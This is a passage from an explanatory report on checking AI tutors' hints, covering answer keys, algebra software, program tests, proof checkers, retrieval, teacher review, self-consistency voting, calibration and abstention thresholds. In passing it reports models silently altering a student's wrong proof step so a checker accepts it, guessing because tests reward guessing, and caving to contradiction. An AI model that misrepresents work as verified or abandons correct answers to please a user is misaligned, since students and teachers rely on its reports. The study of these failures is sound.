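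A key can also pull the tutor towards one method. In *LeanTutor*, Patel, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o mini translate proofs about whole numbers, step by step, into a formal language that a computer can check. The model translated 33% of the steps correctly without help and 57% when it had an instructor's solution. But in 51% of its wrong translations, it had copied a step from that solution instead of translating the step it was given. When the right translation didn't appear in the instructor's solution, the model translated the step correctly only 32% of the time, about as often as with no solution. A tutor whose key shows the usual method for dividing fractions could likewise misread the work of a student who divides 3/4 by 1/8 by counting eighths.

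Teachers can also list common mistakes and write a response to each, but they have to anticipate every mistake, as *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026) points out. A list also tends to give the tutor several explanations to choose from. *Probe Before You Preach* (Xu and Yu, 2026) examined public data from Eedi, the maths platform in the LearnLM trial, and found that of the 2,258 skills linked to misconceptions, 2,118 are linked to at least two.

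Answer keys need checking too. In *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education*, Shapiro and Lindemann (2026) describe CourseChat, a business-school tutor with 435 stored quiz questions, each with a key and hints. Their tests showed that the software graded answers consistently, but instructors had not yet reviewed the questions, so if a key was wrong, the software would have marked good answers wrong just as consistently.

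### Algebra software

Algebra software can check lines of working that aren't in an answer key. *Catch It Where It Happens* (2026) describes a system that uses one such program, SymPy, to test a model's claims while the model is still writing. If a claimed equality contains only numbers, SymPy works out both sides and compares them. If it contains letters, SymPy tries several values for them. To test whether 2 + 3x equals 5x, it might try x = 1, which gives 5 on both sides, and then x = 2, which gives 8 and 10. One clear disagreement is enough to reject the claim, but agreement at a few values doesn't prove it. The system interrupts the model only when a claim fails the test, so the model continues if SymPy can't evaluate the claim or runs out of time.

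When a student rewrites an equation, software can check the step by solving the lines before and after it and comparing the solutions. If the student goes from 2 + 3x = 20 to 5x = 20, the solution changes from x = 6 to x = 4, so the step is wrong. The comparison doesn't show whether the student added the 2 and the 3 or misread the 2 as 2x. The software also can't test a hint like "is that appropriate?", which contains no equation. A designer could have the tutor record the line that the hint is meant to lead to, hidden from the student, and have the software check that line instead.

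Connecting a model to such software doesn't always make it more accurate. In *Grading the Graders* (2026), a model working alone solved all 20 problems in a test set, three times in a row. When it had to split each problem into parts for SymPy to check, it solved 16, 15 and 13, mainly because it split some of them badly. Since the model made no errors when working alone, the test couldn't show any gain in accuracy from checking. In a separate case, the software did catch an answer that someone had deliberately altered. These tests didn't involve students, but a tutor for easy algebra might lose accuracy in the same way.

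### One wrong answer, several causes

In an example from Xu and Yu, a student works out (−2)² and writes −4. Software confirms that the answer should be 4, but it can't confirm the tutor's explanation that the student squared the 2 and put the minus sign back afterwards.

That may be right, but a student who thinks that squaring means multiplying by 2 would also get −4, and so might a student who knows the rule and made a slip. A stricter check, in which software applies the suspected mistake to the problem and compares the result with the student's answer, wouldn't help much because both mistakes give −4. Xu and Yu prove that if a model has only the question and the answer, reasoning for longer can't tell it anything more about which mistake this student made.

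The tutor needs new evidence, and one way to get it is to set another problem on which the explanations predict different answers.

| What the student does | (−2)² | (−3)² | (−2)³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the correct rule | 4 | 9 | −8 |
| Applies the power first, then the minus sign | −4 | −9 | −8 |
| Multiplies by the power | −4 | −6 | −6 |

The problem (−3)² distinguishes all three. A bad choice would be (−2)³, because a student who still misunderstands the minus sign would get it right and seem to have corrected the mistake. Software can search for good follow-up problems if someone has listed the possible mistakes.

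Xu and Yu haven't tested this with students, who may not apply a mistaken rule consistently. A student who answers 9 may have slipped the first time, or may have thought harder when a second problem appeared. Asking students to show their working first, as *The Path to Conversational AI Tutors* (2026) recommends, is simpler and can reveal causes that aren't on any list.

More evidence doesn't guarantee a better diagnosis, though. *A Plan-Tracing Interface for AI-Supported Algorithm Planning* (2026) describes a study in which students planned programs in ordinary language, and some also traced what their plan would do so that the model wouldn't have to guess. The model found the first wrong step in 74% of plans with traces and 80% of those without.

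### Running the student's program

In programming, the usual check is to run the student's code on test inputs and compare the results with the correct output. Passing shows that the program is correct only if the tests cover every relevant case, as *Prompt-Based Cost-Effective Evaluation and Operation of ChatGPT* (2025) notes. Suppose a student writes a program to find the largest number in a list. It starts with 0 and replaces that value whenever it finds a larger number. The program passes every test with positive numbers, but for −3 and −7 it returns 0 instead of −3. A tutor that relied on tests with only positive numbers would tell the student that the program was correct.

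*Automating Human Tutor-Style Programming Feedback* (2023) measured how much tests improve hints. GPT-4 wrote a one-sentence hint for each of 79 faulty Python programs by students. In one version, it also received a test that the program had failed. In another, it received both that test and a corrected program. To get the corrected program, the researchers had GPT-4 write ten repairs, tested them all, and kept the one that passed every test with the fewest changes. Two experienced tutors judged whether each hint was correct, useful and clear, and whether it gave too much away.

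| Source of the hint | Good hints, basic algorithms | Good hints, text patterns | Good hints, data analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 66% | 85% | 78% |
| GPT-4 with a failed test | 72% | 85% | 85% |
| GPT-4 with a failed test and a corrected program | 82% | 92% | 93% |
| The same, after screening | 95% | 98% | 96% |
| Human tutors | 92% | 92% | 92% |

To screen each hint, the system used the weaker GPT-3.5 as a simulated student. GPT-3.5 tried to repair the program ten times with GPT-4's full explanation of the fault and ten times without it. A repair counted as successful if it passed the tests. The system sent the hint only if the explanation seemed to help. In one case, GPT-3.5 succeeded eight times without the explanation and never with it, so the system rejected the hint. After three rejections, the system sent no hint. This happened for 17 of the 79 programs, and a teacher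 would have to help those students.

The screening worked less well when GPT-4 played the student, because it often repaired the program even when the explanation was wrong. The same problem may have hidden the harm of wrong diagnoses in Lee and colleagues' simulation, which used GPT-5-mini. The samples were small and the models are old, but the tests clearly improved the hints by helping GPT-4 find the fault in the program, though it still had to guess why the student made the mistake.

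Tests are not an external check if the model writes them too. Heickal and Lan (2026), in *A Classroom Study of LLM-Generated Feedback Intervention in Introductory Programming*, studied 215 students on an American university course in autumn 2025. When a student's program failed, GPT-4o mini sometimes wrote a new test to expose the fault. Only 66% of these tests worked. Another 10% exposed nothing, and 24% failed even the correct reference program, so a student who trusted one would have been trying to produce the wrong output. The software could have caught that 24% by running each new test on the reference program before showing it to the student.

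The same model also wrote hints in words, and GPT-4.1 rated 92.5% of a sample of 442 as helpful and 2% as incorrect. Those figures are less certain than the ones for the tests, because they are one model's ratings of another's output. When Pisan's tutor runs student code, the tests determine whether the code is correct, and the model may report that result but not declare code correct itself.

### Proof checkers

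Logic and proof seem well suited to automatic checking because every step must follow from earlier ones. Models still make mistakes, though. In *The Promise and Limits of LLMs in Constructing Proofs and Hints* (2025), the best of four models got 84.4% of the steps right in logic proofs. A proof checker such as Lean can catch the wrong steps, because it accepts a proof only if every step is valid. But Lean can check only proofs written in its own formal language, so a model usually has to translate the student's proof first.

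Patel and colleagues had GPT-4o mini alone and their tutor, which combines the same model with Lean, give feedback on 21 incorrect proofs. Graduate students scored the feedback for accuracy from 1 to 5 without knowing which system had written it. Lean raised the score for hints from 3.1 to 3.7 and the score for suggested next steps from 2.8 to 3.7. Descriptions of the student's error scored 3.4 with or without Lean. This fits the fact that Lean can confirm that a next step leads to a complete proof but can't confirm a description of what the student did wrong.

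These scores also overstate the tutor's performance, because the 21 proofs came from the 30% of incorrect proofs that the model had translated successfully. When a translation fails, Lean reports an error, which the tutor may mistake for an error in the student's proof.

Several of the same researchers later tried a similar system with students on a university linear algebra course. In *LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026), experts reviewed 137 proofs that students wrote during 23 sessions. The system accepted only one of the wrong steps it had translated faithfully, which it had misclassified as a known fact and never sent to Lean. But it also reported errors in 11 of 56 correct proofs and marked another 4 as incomplete.

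The translation was a bigger weakness. The system mistranslated 22 of the 117 wrong steps, often by silently correcting a mistake so that Lean would accept the step. A false step could then appear as verified. LeanSide reduces this risk by showing students in ordinary language how it interpreted each step. Students sometimes found their mistake by noticing that the system's version differed from theirs, but in three cases they missed the change.

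Even when Lean correctly rejected a step, only 61 of 97 error messages explained what was wrong with it. Lean reports the small logical requirement that failed, which may be far from the idea the student misunderstood. The researchers kept the student's proof from the model that put these messages into words, to see how much Lean's own output helped. A model that saw the proof would probably explain the mistake better, as ChatGPT did in one example, but Lean wouldn't have checked that explanation.

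Some logic teachers avoid the translation problem by having students write in the formal language themselves. According to *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (2026), the software then gives reliable feedback on the formal steps, and the student has to work out what it means.

### Searching the course texts

History and biology have no equivalent of Lean. A common substitute is retrieval, in which software searches the course materials and gives the model the passages that best match the student's question. The tutor can then cite those passages, and a simple program can check that each cited page exists. That check would have caught the invented chapter on bread prices.

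Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing RAG and GraphRAG for Page-Level Retrieval Question Answering*, tested retrieval with 477 questions about an undergraduate maths textbook. They scored each answer from 0 to 1 by its word overlap with a reference answer. Retrieval raised GPT-4o mini's score from 0.475 to 0.552 at best, and the score of a weaker model, Qwen3.5-35B, from 0.276 to 0.384. These scores are not accuracy rates, and word overlap is a poor measure in maths because two correct answers can look different.

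The best search method ranked the right page first 69% of the time and put it among the top ten 99% of the time. About a third of its wrong first choices came from a different chapter. It would probably miss more often with real students' questions, because the test questions shared much of their wording with the pages.

Retrieval also helps only if the model follows the text it receives. Jain, Cui and Chen (2025), in *Aligning LLMs for the Classroom with Knowledge-Based Retrieval*, tested this with deliberately altered textbooks, which included changes such as a claim that night-vision goggles detect ultraviolet light instead of infrared. A tutor passes by repeating the altered claim. Following the text is useful when a syllabus has changed and the model's knowledge is out of date, but a tutor that does so will also repeat a textbook's mistakes.

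The model can still misread a passage that is correct and relevant. Shapiro and Lindemann warn that a valid citation can accompany a wrong interpretation of the source, and that CourseChat's relevance score measures how well a passage matches the question, not whether the answer is right. A citation at least gives the student something to look up, but a textbook can't show what a particular student misunderstood.

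### Review by a teacher

A teacher can catch mistakes that none of this software can, such as when the tutor asks a correct question about the wrong problem. Checking every message before the student sees it, as in the LearnLM trial, is too expensive for most schools, so a teacher would more likely read a sample afterwards.

A small sample will reveal common errors but not rare ones. Suppose 30 students each receive 600 messages in a term, 18,000 in all, and a teacher reads 180 chosen at random. If 2% of the messages are wrong, the teacher should find three or four. If 0.1% are wrong, students have received about 18 wrong messages, but the chance that the sample contains none of them is

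0.999¹⁸⁰ ≈ 84%.

The teacher would find more errors by reading conversations in which a student objected, stayed stuck or failed a later question. Those conversations aren't typical, though, so the school would still need a random sample to estimate how often the tutor is wrong.

Students can also ask for a review themselves. *aiPlato* (Dange, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) describes a physics homework platform with an "Ask Human Tutor" button. In the study, students lost 25% of the credit if they used any of the help features, and more if they saw the full solution. A school that wants to hear about wrong hints shouldn't take credit away from students for reporting them.

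Teachers have to infer what a student was thinking, which even the trained people in Cohn and colleagues' study found difficult. Teachers may also approve hints that don't help. *Bridging Gaps Between Student and Expert Evaluations of AI-Generated Programming Hints* (2025) examines cases where experts rated a hint highly but the student found it unhelpful.

### Judging hints by later results

A school or company can also look at what students do after a hint. Suppose a tutor has two hints for the same mistake and chooses between them at random. Each goes to 200 students. Of those who see hint A, 60% solve the next problem without help, compared with 45% of those who see hint B. The standard error, which measures how much such a gap would typically vary by chance, is

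√(0.60 × 0.40 ÷ 200 + 0.45 × 0.55 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.049.

The gap of 0.15 is about three standard errors. If the hints were equally good, a gap that large would appear only about once in 400 comparisons. The school can therefore tell that hint B needs attention before anyone judges the hint itself. The result doesn't show whether B is false, confusing or aimed at the wrong mistake, so a teacher still has to read it.

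This works for pre-written hints because many students see each one. When a language model writes a new hint every time, only one student sees each hint. That student's result is weak evidence of the hint's quality, since the student may fail after a good hint or succeed despite a bad one.

Designers can group similar hints, for example by the mistake they address, or compare two versions of the tutor's instructions. But a few wrong hints may barely change a group's average. If 5% of the hints in a group are wrong, and a wrong hint cuts a student's chance of solving the next problem from 60% to 30%, the group's success rate falls by only 1.5 points, to 58.5%. To detect that drop as clearly as the gap between hints A and B, a company would need about 19,000 students in each group. Later results are therefore more useful for learning which style of hint works better than for finding individual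 wrong hints.

Whether hints appear to help also depends on which result is measured. Heickal and Lan randomly varied whether students received a hint in words, an AI-written test or no AI feedback after a failed attempt. The next attempt passed more tests 34.5% of the time after a hint in words and 31.4% after no feedback, a difference that could easily be chance. But the odds that a student eventually solved the problem were 2.3 times as high with hints in words. The researchers describe this as an association, because students received feedback only when they had failed. The result also concerns the problem the hint was about, so it is weak evidence that students could solve a new one.

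Success on the next problem is also an imperfect test of a hint. Suppose hint A is "subtract 2 from both sides, then divide by 3" and hint B is "what would undo the addition?" If the next problem is 4 + 5x = 19, students who saw A can repeat the same two steps with new numbers. Many will succeed without knowing why the steps work, and a week later they may not know how to solve 3(x + 2) = 21. A tutor that favoured the hints with the best results on the next problem would gradually give more of the answer away.

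A fairer test would give students a problem they can't solve by copying the hint's steps, some days later and without the tutor. The delay matters because what helps immediately may not last. Shapiro and Lindemann cite experiments by Roediger and Karpicke in which students who reread a passage sometimes did better straight away, while those who practised recalling it remembered more later. But the delay also gives students time to learn from lessons, homework and friends, which makes the effect of a single hint even harder to detect.

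## What a model's own uncertainty can reveal

A tutor often has no answer key, program test or teacher to check a hint before the student reads it. It can still run the same question through its model again, or prompt the model to rate its confidence. Both checks take little compute, and they are better at catching occasional mistakes than ones the model makes every time.

### Asking the same question several times

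A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it may solve the same problem differently on each attempt. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) prompted a model to reason step by step, collected 40 solutions to each problem, and kept the most common final answer. They expected correct solutions to agree more than wrong ones, because different sound methods lead to the same answer, while mistakes tend to lead to different ones. On a set of school word problems, this method raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM model from 56.5% to 74.4%.

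The vote also gives a measure of confidence:

agreement = number of samples with the most common answer ÷ number of samples.

A shop raises an £80 price by 25% and then cuts the new price by 25%. If a tutor solves this problem ten times and gets £75 eight times and £80 twice, it should use £75, with 80% agreement. If its answers split evenly, it has good reason not to write a hint yet.

Wang and colleagues point out, however, that comparing samples requires a fixed set of possible answers or some way to tell whether two pieces of text agree. Two good hints about the same mistake may share almost no words. A tutor would therefore have to vote on something other than the hint's wording, such as the final answer, the next line of working or a label for the student's mistake.

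Voting also makes the tutor more accurate on problems the model usually gets right and less accurate on those it usually gets wrong. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the tutor takes 11 independent samples. If each sample has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right about 75% of the time, but if each has a 40% chance, that falls to about 25%.

### ChatGPT's maths hints in 2023

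Pardos and Bhandari (2024), in *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, gave ChatGPT 3.5 about 75 textbook problems and treated each solution it wrote as a hint. Six undergraduates checked the answers and the working. The researchers then tried self-consistency, generating ten solutions per problem and keeping the most common answer.

| Subject | Wrong hints, one sample | Wrong hints, most common of ten |
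|---|---|---|
| Elementary algebra | 25% | 0% |
| Intermediate algebra | 47% | 2% |
| College algebra | 27% | 2% |
| Statistics | 29% | 13% |

The figures after voting are averages over the six checkers, so 2% is less than one problem. In statistics, ChatGPT's most common answer was still wrong on about three of the 24 problems.

Voting on final answers was unusually effective here because every hint that failed the check had a wrong final answer as well as wrong working. It would have missed most of the flawed algebra conversations that Gupta and colleagues reviewed, because those still ended in the right answer.

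Pardos and Bhandari also measured learning in 274 adults recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Everyone took a three-question test, practised on five problems, and then retook the same test.

| Help during practice | Score before | Score after | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's hints | 43.5% | 60.5% | 17.0 |
| Hints written by human tutors | 53.5% | 65.1% | 11.6 |
| No hints | 55.2% | 57.0% | 1.9 |

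The ChatGPT group gained significantly more than the group without hints, but the difference between ChatGPT hints and human hints could easily be due to chance. More of the ChatGPT group had been assigned college algebra, the hardest subject, which helps explain why they started lower and finished below the human-hint group.

One of the researchers had checked ChatGPT's hints and removed every problem with a faulty one before anyone practised, so these gains don't show that wrong hints are harmless or that voting makes hints safe. The hints were also full worked solutions, so the study didn't test withholding answers. Checking took about 38 seconds per hint, which suggests that a school with a fixed set of problems should have someone read the hints. Voting makes more sense when the tutor writes hints during the conversation.

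### How sure the model says it is

Asking for a confidence figure takes one request instead of ten. The figure is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that when a model states 80% confidence, it is right about 80% of the time. To measure this, researchers sort answers into groups by stated confidence and calculate the expected calibration error:

error = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group × |accuracy − average confidence|).

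Suppose a tutor writes 100 hints. It assigns 95% confidence to 60 of them, of which 48 are right, and 65% confidence to the other 40, of which 26 are right. The calibration error is 0.6 × |0.80 − 0.95| + 0.4 × |0.65 − 0.65| = 0.09. A perfectly calibrated model scores zero. A model that is right 75% of the time and assigns 75% confidence to every hint also scores zero, but its confidence doesn't help identify the wrong hints. For that, confidence also has to be higher for right hints than for wrong ones.

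Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?*, tested both properties on a task close to tutoring. Seven open models judged whether students' science answers met one requirement of a marking scheme. The models' stated confidence was better calibrated than agreement among five samples, with an average calibration error of 0.166 compared with 0.229. The samples were unanimous in 89.5% of cases, but the models were right in only about 70% to 78%. Even if every split vote was wrong, at least one in eight unanimous verdicts must also have been wrong.

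Stated confidence was still poor at separating right verdicts from wrong ones. Given one of each, the right verdict had the higher confidence only about 57% to 64% of the time, where chance would be 50%. If a school had wanted to accept only the most confident verdicts, with no more than 10% of those wrong, it could have accepted between 4% and 31% of all verdicts with the four larger models, depending on the set of questions. A teacher would have had to mark the rest.

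More capable models are better at judging their own uncertainty. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 200 multiple-choice questions, some deliberately unknowable. It used the Brier score, the average of (confidence − result)², where the result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. Someone who guesses among four options and states 25% confidence scores 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as the one human volunteer, at 0.105. Five models did worse than the guesser, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small, recent model, scored 0.367. A school can't assume that a new model's stated confidence is informative, particularly if its tutor runs on a cheap model.

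A model's internal activity may also indicate its accuracy better than the confidence it states. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a pattern in models' internal activity that tracked how likely they were to be right, but it was almost unrelated to the pattern behind their stated confidence. Adjusting the stated confidence to match the internal estimate improved calibration. This adjustment requires access to the model's internals, which a company renting a commercial model for its tutor doesn't normally have.

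### When every sample makes the same mistake

Ten samples from one model are less independent than ten people's opinions because they can all share the same misconception. If the model has learned that a 25% rise and a 25% cut cancel out, it may answer £80 every time for an item that started at £80, and the agreement will be 100%. Repeated sampling measures how much the model's answers vary, so it can't detect a misconception that produces the same answer each time.

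Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, found that models often repeat the same wrong answer to hard questions. Students on a graduate computing course had each drawn 50 answers per question from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, using their own prompts. On graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini's answers agreed less often but were about as accurate. For 28% of the questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every student who tried it, so rewording the prompt wouldn't have exposed the error.

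The 48% isn't an error rate for a tutor of school maths, because the questions were very hard, the model is no longer among the best, and a few of the official answers may be wrong. Some of the agreement came from the order of the options. When Ding shuffled them, GPT-4.1's majority answer stayed the same on only 56% of questions. Changing the order between samples may therefore be a simple way to improve self-consistency for multiple-choice problems.

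Better models may not remove the problem. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) looked for errors that a model repeated in all 15 extra samples. In two families of open models, errors that varied between samples became much rarer as the models got larger, while repeated errors stayed about as common or became slightly more so. A detector that measured how much the samples differed in meaning found the varying errors easily, but it scored between 0.36 and 0.54 on the repeated ones, where 0.5 is chance. If the same holds for today's largest models, repeated sampling will catch a shrinking share of the remaining errors.

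*Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much of the agreement on wrong answers comes from a model's stable preference for one wrong answer to a particular question. For GPT-4.1, such preferences accounted for 81% to 93% of that agreement on the graduate science questions and 59% to 78% on competition maths. For five open models, they accounted for nearly all of it. The analysis doesn't explain where the preferences come from.

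Diagnosing a student's mistake is especially vulnerable to this. A model that always assumes the most common cause of a wrong answer will give that diagnosis in every sample, even for students who made a different mistake.

### Asking a second model

A different model could still share the misconception. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that models often make the same mistakes. In one public set of test results covering 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they had chosen the same wrong option about 60% of the time. Choosing among the wrong options at random would give a third. Models from the same company had more errors in common, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. One possible reason is that models learn from much of the same text, which may contain the same misconceptions. Some of the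 shared "errors" may also be faults in the answer key.

Adding more models doesn't necessarily solve this. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, but the vote couldn't identify which one.

Tan and colleagues give a more encouraging figure. Llama 3.1 70B repeated only 9.6% of the errors that the much smaller Qwen2.5-14B made in every sample. This is compatible with the 60% figure, which covers only questions that both models got wrong. Suppose a second model correctly answers 80% of the questions the first model got wrong, and gives the first model's answer on 60% of the rest. It then repeats only 0.2 × 0.6 = 12% of the first model's errors. Tan and colleagues also used free-text questions, on which two models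 are less likely to give the same wrong answer than on questions with four options.

A second model is therefore useful when it solves the problem itself and the tutor compares the answers. Having it review the wording of a hint is a weaker check. *Dean of LLM Tutors* (2025), which describes a system that reviews feedback this way, recommends treating the review as a safeguard rather than a guarantee, because the reviewer has access only to the feedback and not to what the student understands. When Cohn and colleagues tested three models on diagnosing students' mistakes, the models agreed with one another far more than with people.

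### When the tutor should hold back a hint

Once a tutor has a reasonable estimate of its chance of being right, it still has to decide whether that is high enough. Let p be that chance, b the benefit to the student of a right hint, and h the harm from a wrong one. If the tutor gives no guidance, the student gains and loses nothing. The expected value of guiding is

p × b − (1 − p) × h,

which is above zero when p × (b + h) is greater than h, or

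p > h ÷ (b + h).

If a wrong hint does three times as much harm as a right one does good, the tutor should guide only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. If the harm is half the benefit, the threshold drops to about 33%. A hint that asks the student to calculate something can therefore have a lower threshold than one that asks the student to agree with an idea.

Abstaining usually has some value, a, which makes the threshold (h + a) ÷ (b + h). Suppose b = 1 and h = 3. If a teacher can help within minutes, a might be 0.4, which raises the threshold to 85%. If the student would give up and copy from an ordinary chatbot, a might be −0.4, which lowers the threshold to 65%. Nobody has measured b, h or a for a real tutor, so choosing a threshold requires a judgement about which mistake is worse.

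Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose the same rule for testing models. A test would give one point for a right answer and none for "I don't know", and would deduct t ÷ (1 − t) points for a wrong answer, so a model would expect to gain by answering only if its confidence exceeded the threshold t. At a threshold of 75%, the penalty is three points (the paper prints two, but its formula gives three). But nine of the ten widely used tests they examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty, so a model that always guesses scores higher than an equally knowledgeable one that abstains. They argue that companies teach models to guess by training them to do well on such tests.

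Models also don't reliably apply a confidence threshold themselves. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that Google's Gemma 27B normally abstained only when its confidence was below about 39%. That threshold would suit a task in which a wrong answer does about 0.6 times as much harm as a right one does good. Giving the model an explicit threshold helped, but it weighted its own confidence only about two-thirds as heavily as the threshold. It is safer to have ordinary software compare the two numbers, just as ordinary software handles the limits on help in Pisan's tutor.

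The software also needs a confidence score that reflects how often it is right. In the grading study by Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues, 86% of the confidence scores from the two single-request methods were above 0.8, so a threshold of 0.75 would have let through nearly everything, including most of the mistakes. A company should test its tutor on a few hundred problems that teachers have marked and find the score above which the tutor is right often enough.

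A tutor that abstains can still ask to see the student's working, or pass the question to a teacher. *Automated Feedback Generation for Undergraduate Mathematics* (2026) recommends that a system admit when it can't solve a question or can't tell whether a solution is correct. Pardos and Bhandari suggest presenting a fallible tutor as an "imperfect robot", so that students read its hints critically.

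### Learning from disagreement with the student

The student is another source of evidence, and one that costs nothing to consult. How much a disagreement reveals depends on how often the student is right. Suppose a tutor is right on 95% of problems and the student on a share s, and their errors are independent. Count two wrong answers as a disagreement. The tutor is wrong on 5% of problems, and each of those produces a disagreement. The tutor is right and the student wrong on 0.95 × (1 − s) of them. So

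chance that the tutor is wrong, given a disagreement = 0.05 ÷ [0.05 + 0.95 × (1 − s)].

For 10,000 problems this gives:

| | Student right 70% of the time | Student right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Tutor right, student wrong | 2,850 | 475 |
| Tutor wrong, student right | 350 | 475 |
| Both wrong | 150 | 25 |
| All disagreements | 3,350 | 975 |
| Share in which the tutor is wrong | 15% | 51% |

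When the weaker student disagrees, the tutor is still 85% likely to be right, above the 75% threshold. When the stronger student disagrees, the tutor is slightly more likely to be wrong than right, so it should stop guiding until it has checked its answer.

In practice, the tutor's and the student's errors aren't fully independent. Both may mistakenly treat the price changes as cancelling out, and then they agree on £80 and nothing looks wrong. A student who has followed the tutor's hints will also tend to reach the tutor's answer. The comparison is therefore most informative when the student commits to an answer before getting any help, as many withholding tutors already ask students to do.

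The table doesn't justify always adopting the student's answer. With the weaker student, the tutor would correct 350 of its own errors but abandon 2,850 right answers. With the stronger student, it would correct 475 errors and abandon 475 right answers, for no net gain. A student's objection doesn't prove the tutor wrong, but it is a reason to solve the problem again.

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, studied how models respond to being contradicted. Gemma 3 12B chose between two possible latitudes for a city. The researchers then told it what another model had supposedly answered and how accurate that model was. An ideal reasoner with confidence c, contradicted by an adviser who is right with probability a, would lower its confidence to

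c × (1 − a) ÷ [c × (1 − a) + (1 − c) × a].

A reasoner that is 90% confident in its answer should still be 79% confident after an adviser who is right 70% of the time contradicts it, so it should keep its answer. When Gemma couldn't see its first answer, it reacted to contradiction about 2.6 times as strongly as it should have. Even when the adviser was right only half the time, no better than chance, Gemma usually switched unless its confidence was above 77%. When it could see its first answer, it kept that answer too often. It switched after 39% of contradictions, compared with 85% when the answer was hidden. GPT-4o also showed both tendencies.

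Two-option questions about latitude are very different from tutoring, and the models tested are old. But an ordinary tutoring chat also contains the tutor's earlier answer, which may make it stick to that answer, and the student's objection, which may make it give in. Neither helps the tutor work out who is right, so a proper recheck would start a new conversation containing only the problem. Macina and colleagues' results also support leaving out the student's answer, since some models did much worse at problems after seeing a wrong one.

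If the fresh solution matches the student's answer, the tutor should withdraw its hint and say so. If it matches the tutor's first answer, the tutor can keep its position and ask the student to find the line where their working differs. If it matches neither, the tutor should abstain. A fresh attempt by the same model will catch a slip but probably repeat a stable misconception, so when a strong student keeps disagreeing, the tutor should use a second model or an outside check.

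The school can also use these disagreements to find the tutor's errors. On the table's assumptions, a teacher who read 100 of the stronger student's disagreements would find about 51 errors, compared with five in 100 problems picked at random.

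## Subjects in which students cannot check the tutor

A strong student's objections can expose a tutor's mistakes, but a beginner often has no answer of their own to compare with the tutor's. Suppose a student in the first month of Spanish correctly writes "el problema", and the tutor asks which article goes with nouns ending in -a. Most such nouns take "la", so the student changes the phrase to "la problema". Any Spanish teacher would know that "problema" is an exception, but this student can't tell that the original answer was right.

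If a tutor suggests cutting an essay's opening paragraph, two good teachers may disagree about whether that would improve the essay, and more study wouldn't settle it. The essay writer needs to know that the advice is only one reader's opinion, whereas the Spanish student needs someone to correct the hint.

### How many learners notice an error

For *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?* (2025), Li, Song and colleagues built a chatbot to teach introductory statistics and programmed it to make factual errors in the material. The 177 college students and adult learners who took part could also use an online textbook and search the web, and they earned a small bonus for reporting problems with a button under each reply. They still had only about a 15% chance of successfully reporting an error, according to *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025),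 an article from Stevens Institute of Technology, where Li works.

Participants who encountered errors got 25 to 30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60 to 66% for those who didn't. The study was only partly experimental, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The researchers also aimed the errors at what people were trying to learn, so the loss is larger than a tutor's occasional, scattered errors would cause. The 15% figure may be slightly too low, since some people may have noticed an error without reporting it.

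Students who have studied a subject can also miss an AI's errors. Dang and Nguyen, in *Distinguishing Fact from Fiction*, report that only 20% of 211 second-year students at a British business school found the false information in an AI-written answer. Their *Student Attitudes and Skills in a World of AI Hallucinations* explains that the answer came from ChatGPT-3.5 and was part of the students' graded econometrics coursework. The students knew the answer contained false information, and their marks depended on finding it.

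Engineering students did far better in a small survey at Duke University. Deutsch and Oca (2026), in *Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, showed 38 students four GPT-5.1 solutions to physics questions. Two of the solutions were wrong. All the students had taken or were taking a relevant course.

| Study | Learners | What they had to do | Errors caught |
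|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 177 people learning statistics | Report any problem while studying | About 15% |
| Dang and Nguyen | 211 economics and management students | Find the error in a coursework answer | 20% |
| Deutsch and Oca | 38 engineering students | Say whether each solution is correct | 92% |

The tasks explain part of the difference. Students who only have to say whether an answer is right can catch about half the errors by guessing, or all of them by rejecting every answer. The engineers also rejected 21% of the correct solutions. Suppose a tutor is right in 95% of its replies and students judge them as these engineers did. Out of 1,000 replies, the students would reject 46 of the 50 wrong ones and about 200 of the 950 right ones, so about four in five of their rejections would be mistakes.

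Still, the engineers' result is encouraging in one way, because the students' own knowledge exposed errors that asking GPT-5.1 again probably would not have. The model had given the same wrong answer to each of the two questions in most of 100 attempts.

Students can sometimes learn despite wrong guidance. In *When LLMs Hallucinate*, Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 252 learners on a maths platform to get accurate AI feedback, feedback with errors half the time, feedback with errors every time, or no feedback. Learners whose feedback always contained errors improved more than those with no feedback. They also spent longer on the problems and were more confused, and the researchers suggest that these learners noticed the errors and thought harder as a result.

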